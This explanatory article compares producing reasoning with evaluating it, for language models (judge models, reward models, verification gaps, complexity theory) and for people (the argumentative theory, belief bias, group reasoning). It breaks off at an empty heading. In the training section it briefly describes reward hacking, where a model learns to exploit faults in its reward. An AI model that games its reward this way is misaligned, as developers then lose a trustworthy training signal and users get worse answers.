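# Producing reasoning and evaluating reasoning as separate abilities in AI systems

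## What is the difference between producing reasoning and evaluating it?

Producing reasoning means generating a solution, a proof or an argument. Evaluating reasoning means judging whether it supports its conclusion, whoever wrote it. A student taking a mathematics exam produces reasoning, and the teacher who marks the exam evaluates it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do both, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which solve mathematics problems almost perfectly often give full marks to solutions whose steps do not support the answer.

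Comparing the two abilities takes some vocabulary, most of it from logic.

### Valid, sound and plausible arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) includes a definition of an argument as a conclusion and premises that offer support for it. This definition covers worked solutions to mathematics problems as well as debate. In a worked solution, the facts in the question are the premises and the final answer is the conclusion.

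An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The premises need not actually be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are gold, all gold things are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, although its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must also be true.

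Bad arguments can also have true conclusions. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone concludes that John Paul II is a pope because he lives at the Vatican and every pope lives there. The premises and the conclusion were all true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would imply that a gardener living at the Vatican is a pope. So a true conclusion doesn't show whether the argument for it is good, although a false conclusion does show that a premise or a step is wrong.

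A plausible argument looks like good reasoning even when it is not. The argument about John Paul II, for example, is plausible on a quick reading. Philosophers have studied fallacies, arguments that seem legitimate but are not, for more than two thousand years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tradition that goes back to Aristotle holds that arguing well requires the ability both to produce good arguments and to recognise the bad arguments of others.

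In mathematics, an argument is usually either valid or invalid. In other fields, the premises often make a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, as when someone infers from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. Evaluating such an argument means judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is harder to settle and test than validity.

### Three solutions to one problem

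Answer checking is narrower than evaluation because it means judging only whether the final answer is right. A simple problem shows how much that leaves out: if three pens cost 2 pounds, how much do twelve pens cost?

- Solution A: 12 / 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8.
- Solution B: 12 − 4 = 8.
- Solution C: 12 × 2 = 24.

The right answer is 8 pounds. Anyone with an answer key can reject C and pass A and B, but the key can't distinguish A from B because both end in 8. Telling them apart requires reading the working. In A, the 4 is the number of packs of three in twelve pens, and each pack costs 2 pounds, so the total is 8. B subtracts 4 from 12 without indicating what the 4 stands for, and the calculation never uses the price of the pens. If the shop raised its price to 5 pounds for three, A's method would give 20 pounds, which is right, while B's calculation would still give 8.

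A clever reader can find a way to justify B. Three pens for 2 pounds is the same as a pound per pen with a pound off every pack, so twelve pens cost 12 pounds less 4. That argument is good, but the reader supplied all of it. An evaluator who gives B credit for it has switched from evaluating reasoning to producing it.

C is better reasoned than B in one respect. It misreads the question as saying that a single pen costs 2 pounds, but its multiplication follows from that premise. Judged this way, C is valid but unsound. Answer checking still ranks B higher, because B happens to reach the correct answer despite its invalid reasoning.

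Language models do produce solutions like B, and *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example. A model asked for 15 per cent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and answers 12. The factor should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the two mistakes cancel out. Among 10,734 written solutions from three small models, Advani found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the model. A measure of accuracy would have counted all of these answers as successes. Other language models scored the individual steps, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. The percentages need some care because they depend on that cut-off and on how well the scoring models evaluate reasoning, and because the three models tested were small and are now old.

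### How a language model writes, and how it judges

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), after the text "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.33. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until the model generates a marker that ends the response. A model writes both proofs and verdicts on proofs this way. Since the process is the same, any difference in skill between producing and evaluating reasoning must come from the task and from what the model learned in training.

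A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer or verdict. At first, users could get one by putting worked examples in the prompt, the text they gave the model. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought by default. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training that raised a model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, while its responses grew much longer. The longer chains included passages that went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. A reasoning model therefore does some evaluation while producing reasoning, but it evaluates its own unfinished work, which is a different task from judging someone else's complete solution.

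Those gains came from outcome-based training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps. DeepSeek's system generated 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the known one, and gave a second reward for the correct layout, with the reasoning and the answer each inside its own markers. The system then compared each attempt with its group. If r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the attempt's "advantage" is (r − m) / s. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

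Suppose that 16 attempts at the pens problem all have the right layout, but only four end in the correct answer, 8. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, those four each have an advantage of about 1.7, and the other twelve each have about −0.6. The four get the same advantage even if two used A's working and two used B's. Researchers disagree about whether such training still improves the steps along with the answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found no reliable improvement in how well a chain of thought supports its answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

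A judge model is a language model that grades, ranks or accepts the work of models or people. Its prompt contains the question, one or more responses and some instructions, and it generates a verdict, often with an explanation. Judge models make it practical to evaluate many responses because no person has to read them. The verdict depends heavily on the instructions. One template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to give a score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". A judge could follow it faithfully and give solution B a high mark, because B is clear and its answer is accurate, and the template has no separate criterion for whether the steps support the answer. In some set-ups the judge also receives a reference solution, which is known to be correct, for comparison. This helps where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

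Developers train a process reward model specifically to evaluate reasoning, whereas a general-purpose judge model is usually an ordinary language model instructed to judge. The process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as the answer, an approach that *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes as assessing "intermediate reasoning steps". Ideally, it would give high scores to both steps of solution A and a low score to B's single subtraction. When developers train a model to produce reasoning, these scores can replace or supplement the single reward at the end.

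### Forms of evaluation, and two ways to fail

Researchers ask models to evaluate reasoning in several ways, and the format affects what a result means. In the simplest format, the model accepts or rejects a solution. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that asks whether a response has both the correct answer and correct reasoning for it, and allows only "yes" or "no". "No" would be the right verdict on solution B, but a model could reach it by noticing the missing reason or by wrongly judging 8 to be incorrect, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

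Asking for the first error makes the evaluation more specific, because the evaluator has to identify where the reasoning goes wrong. The first error is the natural target because later steps may be correctly reasoned but still depend on the mistake. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) reports accuracy at finding the first error separately from accuracy at judging individual steps.

A third form of evaluation is to assign a grade. Sun and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct with no flaws in the reasoning, and they count any lower grade as a rejection. Grades allow partial credit, so the grader must judge how much a solution may leave out. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests the grading of students' solutions against a reference answer, lists missing intermediate steps and fine partial-credit decisions among the task's difficulties. Solution A, for example,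 is rather terse, and a strict teacher might take off a mark because it does not say what the 4 stands for.

*Fairness or Fluency* (2026) notes in its survey of judging methods that evaluators can also rank two or more arguments. Ranking is often easier than grading, but it doesn't show whether any of the arguments are good. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a real training set, with two responses to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected response is "Yes." The preferred one claims not to know, then states that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the United States, which is false. Ranking it above "Yes" may be defensible, but accepting it as a good answer would be a mistake.

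The most demanding form of evaluation is writing a critique. A good critique of B would point out that the price plays no part in the calculation. Critiques show the most about how well an evaluator understands an argument, but they are the hardest to score because someone has to evaluate the critique too.

In all these forms, an evaluator can fail by accepting bad reasoning (false acceptance) or by rejecting good reasoning (false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed solutions that the evaluator accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good solutions that it rejects. A single accuracy figure can hide both rates. On a test with 90 good solutions and 10 flawed ones, a judge that accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time but has a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent. A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained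 only flawed solutions. A fair test therefore needs solutions of both kinds, with each rate reported separately. In rankings the two errors occur together, because wrongly preferring B to A overrates B and underrates A.

### Where the difference matters

Whether a false rejection or a false acceptance does more harm depends on the use. In grading, a false rejection means a student loses marks for sound work. The harm from a false acceptance is less obvious: the student who wrote solution B gets full marks and learns that the method works. An automatic marker that only checks answers will make this second mistake whenever flawed reasoning reaches the right answer.

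Peer review depends on evaluation even more heavily, because reviewers of a new proof or scientific paper cannot look up whether its conclusion is true and have to judge the argument. Sun and colleagues expect misleading arguments and faulty science to spread as AI systems write more proofs and papers, unless the ability to evaluate reasoning grows with the ability to produce it. They also expect that models that could evaluate reliably would make useful assistants to reviewers.

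Judge models also supply training signals, where their mistakes can multiply. Outcome-based training needs questions with checkable answers, so for other questions developers often have people or language models compare responses, then train on the preferences. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of responses to general questions. The company ran each comparison four times with the two responses in random order, averaged the scores, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It then used these pairs to train a reward model, whose scores helped train the final system.

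In such an arrangement, accepting a wrong response rewards it, and training makes similar responses more common. Researchers call the result reward hacking, where the model learns to score well by exploiting faults in the reward without getting better at the task. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using learned reward models, including those that score individual reasoning steps, when training on mathematics, code and logic. For general questions, it had no answer key and used preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, after finding that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

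## Is checking an argument easier than producing one?

Checking an argument is often easier than producing one. A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by reading its rows, columns and blocks. Computer scientists have formalized this observation, which gives people a reason to expect AI systems to judge reasoning better than they produce it. That expectation holds only for some arguments. Even when arguments are easy to check in principle, a model that writes good ones may not have learned to check them.

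### Problems with quick checks

Complexity theory is the study of how much work a computer needs to solve a problem. A method counts as quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, there are problems that a computer can't solve quickly even though it can quickly check a certificate for any "yes" answer.

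A program can check a formal proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find, because each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Finding a proof is harder because the number of possible sequences of lines grows exponentially with their length.

A counterexample from July 2026 shows how large the difference between producing and checking an argument can be. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of n complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that such a map sends any two points to different places, so that another polynomial map can reverse it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic,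 used the company's model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes the map out in full. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For example, the third coordinate of the result is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

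Finding such a map by blind search would be much harder than checking one. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. The map consists of three polynomials with up to 120 coefficients each, so a search has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find the map, but calls the check "extremely quick".

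The check also didn't require anyone to read or evaluate the reasoning that led Fable to the map, just as a marker with an answer key doesn't have to read a student's working. The certificate settles that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't explain why the map exists. Tao spends most of the post trying to explain that, and admits to lacking a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

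### Where quick checks run out

At the time of Tao's post, the two-dimensional case of the conjecture was still open. If it is true, no list of points could prove it, because a proof would have to cover every possible map.

A claim that no solution exists can be much harder to check than a claim that one does. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. A computer can check a valid split for n = 7,824 in a second, but their proof that none exists for n = 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

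Checking that proof can take longer than producing it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that generating the proof again took 508 days of processor time, converting it to a more detailed format took 871 days, and checking it took 2,608. The checker had itself been formally proved correct, and a checker without such a proof might have been faster. Still, a check that is quick relative to the length of a proof can be slow if the proof is enormous. Computer scientists suspect that for some problems with no solution, there is no short certificate of that fact, though this too is unproved.

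One bad step is enough to show that an argument fails, and once somebody points it out, others can usually confirm it quickly. To show that an argument contains no mistakes, an evaluator has to check every step.

Ordinary writing leaves out some of those steps. Proofs in natural language contain "implicit assumptions, and leaps in reasoning", as Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* When a writer claims that something clearly follows, the checker has to work out why, which is a small production task. This can go wrong as it did in the pens problem, where a clever reader rescued solution B by supplying the argument for it. In one case that Naik and colleagues describe, the open model GPT-OSS-120B invented a missing justification and accepted the proof without reporting the gap. In another, it repeated a flawed step and approved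 it.

Their results also give some support to the view that checking is easier. Smaller open models came within about 10 percentage points of the strongest models at judging competition proofs, although large models are much better at solving such problems. So a model may not need to be as large to check a proof as to find one, even when it has to fill in some steps.

A sound argument also needs true premises, which logic alone cannot supply. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. An answer key can make a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests can do the same for many programs. But these aids mostly help check results, and questions without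 agreed answers have no key. Even the enormous proof about whole numbers depends on a premise outside the proof, that the formula given to the computer correctly expresses the original problem.

A producer can choose an easy case, while an evaluator has to deal with whatever arrives. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Some evaluators can avoid hard cases by refusing unclear work and asking for something easier to check, as a journal reviewer does when returning a paper with questions. A judge model that must give a verdict on the solution it receives doesn't have that option.

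### Why a good generator need not be a good judge

So far the comparison has been between tasks, but a language model may be good at a harder task without having learned an easier one.

To produce good reasoning, a model needs to give a high total probability to good arguments, which it can do with a few familiar ones alone. To evaluate reasoning, it needs to rank good arguments above bad ones, including arguments it would never write.

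Suppose that there are only ten possible arguments for some conclusion, and that a model writes them with these probabilities:

| Kind of argument | Number | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in a familiar form | 2 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Good, in an unfamiliar form | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Flawed, in a familiar form | 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The model writes a good argument 95.2 per cent of the time. Suppose we use the same probabilities to judge arguments, preferring the more likely of any two. There are 24 ways to pair one of the six good arguments with one of the four flawed ones. This method picks the good argument in all 8 pairs where it is familiar and in none of the 16 where it is unfamiliar, so it is right a third of the time, less often than if we chose at random.

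Training the model further to produce arguments will not necessarily change this. If the probability of each flawed argument falls to 0.0006 and the probability of the familiar good ones rises to compensate, the model will write a good argument 99.8 per cent of the time, but it will still order only 8 of the 24 pairs correctly.

Unfamiliar arguments score badly when judged by likelihood, which reflects fluency and familiarity as well as correctness. A model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If nothing else changes, replacing a word that had a probability of 0.5 with a rare synonym at 0.005 makes the text a hundred times less likely, even though the argument is just as good. Replacing a correct plus sign at 0.9 with a wrong minus sign at 0.1 makes the text only nine times less likely.

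A judge model normally writes a verdict rather than reporting a likelihood, so it won't necessarily make these errors. The example shows only that skill at writing arguments doesn't guarantee a correct ordering, which the model has to learn from something else.

A theorem by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, seems to suggest the opposite. They turn a language model into a judge by accepting any text whose probability exceeds a threshold, and prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the judge's rate of misclassifying texts. A model that seldom writes errors must therefore be a good judge. But the theorem assumes a particular mixture of texts to judge. Half are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data, so unusual good arguments rarely appear. The other half are errors drawn uniformly at random,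 unlike the plausible but flawed proofs that someone might submit, so the most plausible errors count no more than the rest. The bound is also informative only when possible errors far outnumber valid texts, as with a person's birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong.

Whether checking is easier also depends on the training examples. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) compare generating true statements with detecting whether a source ever makes false ones. They build on an earlier proof that a learner who sees only true examples can always learn to generate new ones eventually. They show that learning to detect errors is usually impossible under the same conditions.

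Suppose, for example, that statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and either all are true or exactly one is false. A learner sees the true ones, one at a time and in any order. To generate true statements, it can always pick a number higher than any it has seen or used. It will eventually pass the false statement, if there is one, and make no more mistakes. Now suppose the learner has to judge a source that asserts every statement on the list. If statement 17 has not appeared yet, it may be false or it may appear later, and no number of further examples is certain to settle which.

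Labelled examples of false statements remove the difficulty, because if statement 17 is false, it will eventually appear labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that such labels make detection possible for every collection of this general kind. Their learners have unlimited time and memory, so the theorem doesn't predict how well any actual model will judge. It does show that correct examples can be enough for learning to produce correct statements but not for learning to evaluate them.

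In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that neither ability guaranteed the other, though they tested single facts and not arguments. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Once a model had learned a fact, they trained it on sentences that gave a different answer. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still accepted it along with the new one. None of the new sentences had stated that the old answer was wrong. Earlier in training, the models had shown the opposite pattern, recognising a fact before they could produce it.

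### When judging is simpler to learn

Training a separate evaluator can still be easier than training a generator. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reaches this view by comparing two ways of training on human preferences. Developers can train a generator directly on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, or they can first train a reward model to predict the preferences and then train the generator on its scores. The reward model adds no information about what people prefer, and under idealised assumptions both methods lead to the same generator. Yet when Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using the same preference data and optimiser for both methods, training with a reward model gave better results.

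One explanation is that a good evaluator can be simpler than a good generator, and training can find simple functions from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, an evaluator needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a generator has to learn the right direction at every point. Once training has found a simple evaluator, the second stage only has to search among generators that score well on it.

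If this is right, the advantage should disappear when evaluation is no simpler than production. Two experiments supported this, as using an evaluator brought little or no improvement in either. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which required almost no planning. In the other, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. To predict that score, an evaluator would effectively need to know the reference summary, and a model that knew it could write it out.

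The same experiments are relevant to using likelihood as a judge. Swamy and colleagues compared reward models that started from the same model and learned from the same preferences. Some had to build their score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as a generator does, while others could score the whole response without that constraint. The unconstrained models predicted unseen preferences more accurately.

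This evidence comes from summaries judged by which text a reader would prefer, so it may not fully apply to reasoning. The explanation also implies that an evaluator of reasoning can be easy to train because it learns the wrong standard. If most solutions with right answers in the training data are also well reasoned, "accept solutions with the right answer" will fit the data nearly as well as "accept solutions whose steps all follow", and the first rule is simpler when the model already knows how to solve the problem.

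### Two different gaps

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formula for how useful a model's judgements are for improving what a model produces:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator and g is the verifier, which can be the same model. J(f) is the average quality of the generator's responses, which for mathematics is the share with the right final answer. The verifier gives each response a score, u_g, and the function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 to keep a response and 0 to discard it. The expression f[w(u_g)] is the generator's output after this weighting. The generation-verification gap is how much the average quality of the responses rises when the verifier filters them. If 60 per cent of responses are right before filtering and 72 per cent afterwards, the gap is 12 percentage points. A relative version divides the improvement on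 each question by the room for improvement, so 12 points out of a possible 40 would count as 30 per cent.

A four-by-four sudoku grid is simple to check, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing by filtering their own answers to such puzzles. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8 per cent and gained another 17 points by filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data probably included people checking mathematics, but not sudoku. These models are now old, and current ones would do far better on such small grids, but the result still shows that a model cannot always check answers well just because they are quick to check.

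On trivia questions, filtering improved accuracy by less than one point for models of every size. This fits Swamy and colleagues' view, since knowing whether an answer is right takes much the same knowledge as giving it. It seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models recognise facts before they can produce them, but they showed the models the correct answer, whereas a filter can only choose among answers the model has already written.

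The gap also depends on which model's work the verifier is judging. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with stronger verifiers when the generator was held fixed, but shrank with stronger generators when the verifier was held fixed, because stronger generators' mistakes were harder to detect.

The production-evaluation gap, by contrast, measures how much worse a system is at evaluating solutions to a set of problems than at solving them. A large value therefore indicates weak evaluation, whereas a large generation-verification gap indicates strong verification. The standard of success also differs. Sun and colleagues observe that work on generation-verification gaps usually concerns final answers, whereas they ask whether the model can judge the reasoning.

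Suppose that a model attempts the pens problem 100 times and writes solution A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. A and B reach the right answer, so the model succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts. It then checks only the answers, keeps A and B, and discards C. Every remaining answer is right, so the generation-verification gap is 20 points, the largest possible. But the reasoning in B is invalid, so only 70 of the model's 100 verdicts are correct as judgements of the reasoning. That is a production-evaluation gap of 10 points, even though the same verdicts were all correct as judgements of the answers.

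## Are people better at evaluating reasons than at producing them?

The argumentative theory of reasoning, an influential theory in psychology, holds that people judge other people's arguments more carefully than they construct their own. Mercier and Sperber presented it in the article *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and extended it in the book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). The experiments support the narrower claim that people examine an argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion, and that they normally agree with the conclusions of their own arguments.

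### Why listeners might reason better than speakers

People reach many conclusions without being aware of any argument for them, as when they see that a friend is annoyed. Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean only finding or judging reasons to accept a conclusion. They think this ability evolved mainly to let people exchange arguments, whereas the traditional view is that it evolved to improve each person's own beliefs and decisions.

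Mercier and Sperber's explanation starts with the fact that people depend on what others tell them, even though speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. They use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks listeners make to avoid accepting misinformation. Listeners check the speaker, who may be incompetent or ill-intentioned, and even three-year-olds show the beginnings of this. Listeners also check whether the message fits what they already believe.

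A vigilant listener who rejects every surprising message will miss some that are true and useful. Arguments help listeners miss fewer of these messages. *The Argumentative Theory*, a 2016 review by Mercier, gives an example in which Sarah plans to take subway line A and Martin tells her to take line B. She may not trust him enough to change her plans. If he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she can see for herself why she should.

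The theory predicts that speakers will be biased and lazy. They will mostly look for reasons on their own side (myside bias, or confirmation bias), because reasons for the other side would not help them persuade anyone. They will also settle for the first passable argument. Suppose Martin tells Sarah they should rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah might object that it would lengthen hers, and he could then point out that she travels to work only twice a week. Waiting for her objection takes less effort than preparing for every objection she might raise.

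Listeners, by contrast, should be demanding enough to reject weak arguments and objective enough to accept strong ones, even for conclusions they dislike.

A person reasoning alone has nobody to raise objections. Mercier illustrates this with a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, then find arguments for that answer without checking them. The ball actually costs 5 cents, because if it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

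### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Comparing how people treat their own arguments and other people's is hard because the arguments may differ in quality. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments while believing that someone else had written them.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online chose one of five answers to each of five short logic problems and explained their choices. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer.

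On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. Participants who had answered correctly saw a common wrong answer labelled as their own, and those who had answered wrongly saw the correct one. The answer and argument attributed to another participant were the ones they had written themselves a few minutes earlier, so anyone who kept the answer in the false reminder had rejected their own argument.

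Afterwards Trouche and colleagues described the trick and asked who had noticed it. In the first experiment 53 per cent said they had, although only about a third of them could say which problem it was. The researchers analysed the people who said they had not, leaving out a few who had switched to a third answer. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave very similar results.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
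|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Unaware participants in the analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

More than half of these people rejected an argument they had recently given themselves when they thought it was a stranger's. They were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer, so hostility to strangers' arguments does not fully explain the rejections.

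The second experiment also tested how critical people are while producing an argument. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, the unaware participants changed 24 per cent of their right answers and 20 per cent of their wrong ones, so writing an argument had not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This stage also showed that seeing a problem twice was not enough to improve performance.

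These figures show better discrimination, but not accurate evaluation. In the first experiment, the unaware participants accepted 34 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and rejected 41 per cent of their arguments for right ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent, but part of that rise comes from the design. Participants first chose among five answers and later between two, one of which was always right, so choosing at random would have given 50 per cent. Random choice would not, however, have produced the difference in rejection rates between right and wrong answers.

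The experiments have two other limitations. Trouche and colleagues classified each argument by whether its answer was right, so a bad argument for a right answer counted as a good one. The results therefore don't show whether people evaluated the reasoning or only checked the answer. The analysis also covers a group that was weaker than average at the problems, because people with right answers were more likely to notice the swap. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of them noticed it, compared with 41 per cent of those with wrong answers.

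### When people like the conclusion

The swap made participants think both that a stranger had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Either belief could have made them more critical.

Earlier research suggests that people evaluate arguments much better when they disagree with the conclusion. When they believe the conclusion, they more easily miss the flaw in an invalid argument, such as the one about John Paul II and the Vatican. Psychologists call this belief bias, and the classic study is by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983). As Trouche and colleagues describe it, people who agreed with a conclusion were more likely to call the argument valid and were worse at distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

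Trouche and colleagues include this result in their account. They think people evaluate an argument superficially whenever they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it, and that people are lazy when producing arguments because they always start out agreeing with themselves. On this view, a reader who agrees with an argument's conclusion is in much the same position as its author, and so is a teacher marking a solution that has the right answer.

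People may still evaluate an idea differently simply because it is their own. In a task described by Mercier and Sperber, people have to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. Fewer than one in ten look for evidence against their own hypothesis, even when instructed to. If the experimenter presents a hypothesis as somebody else's, more people seem to try to refute it, and they give it up more readily.

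Belief bias is not absolute. In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, Edward Stupple and Linden Ball pointed out that people spend the most time on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People typically accept 50 to 70 per cent of these arguments, fewer than Stupple and Ball would expect if everyone were only looking for support. The two attribute this to some people setting their beliefs aside and searching for a counterexample.

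People judge arguments they disagree with more critically, but not always more accurately. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber discuss, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods and reached opposite conclusions. Participants consistently rated the study that contradicted their view as much more poorly conducted.

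Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants were mostly producing arguments to defend an opinion, even though the experimenters had asked them to evaluate. They may be right, because in other experiments, people who read an unwelcome argument spent much of the time looking for counterarguments. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, since any biased evaluation can be counted as production.

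Mercier offers some independent support for this reply. If people judge an argument fairly but then reject it because of their own unanswered objections, a conversation should persuade them better than a written message. He cites evidence that messages promoting flu vaccination had little effect, while discussion with experts significantly increased support for it. He still lists as an open question whether prior beliefs bias how people evaluate an argument when they first read or hear it.

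### What happens in groups

Some of the strongest evidence that people evaluate reasons well comes from groups solving logic problems. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

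About 10 per cent of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups reached about 80 per cent. They attribute this to a pattern called "truth wins", in which one member who understands the problem can convince the others.

Transcripts show that most group members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong, which suggests they weren't simply deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Confidence doesn't seem to explain the result either. Mercier cites experiments on problems like the bat and ball in which people who had given a wrong answer read an argument for the right one. Their confidence in the wrong answer didn't affect how likely they were to accept the argument.

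Evaluation alone can't account for all of the improvement. If one person in ten solves the card problem alone, about 41 per cent of randomly formed groups of five will include someone who has solved it (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). If groups could only pick out an answer that a member already had, at most about 41 per cent would succeed. To reach 80 per cent, many groups must produce the answer during the discussion. Mercier and Sperber say that groups do this by rejecting members' wrong answers and proposing new ones, or by combining the correct parts of several. Good evaluation helps the group produce a better answer, so the final score doesn't measure the two abilities separately.

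The benefit also depends on disagreement. When people who share an opinion discuss it, they tend to give each other more arguments for it without examining any of them closely, and the group's view can become more extreme. We would expect this from belief bias.

### Does one-sided reasoning have a purpose?

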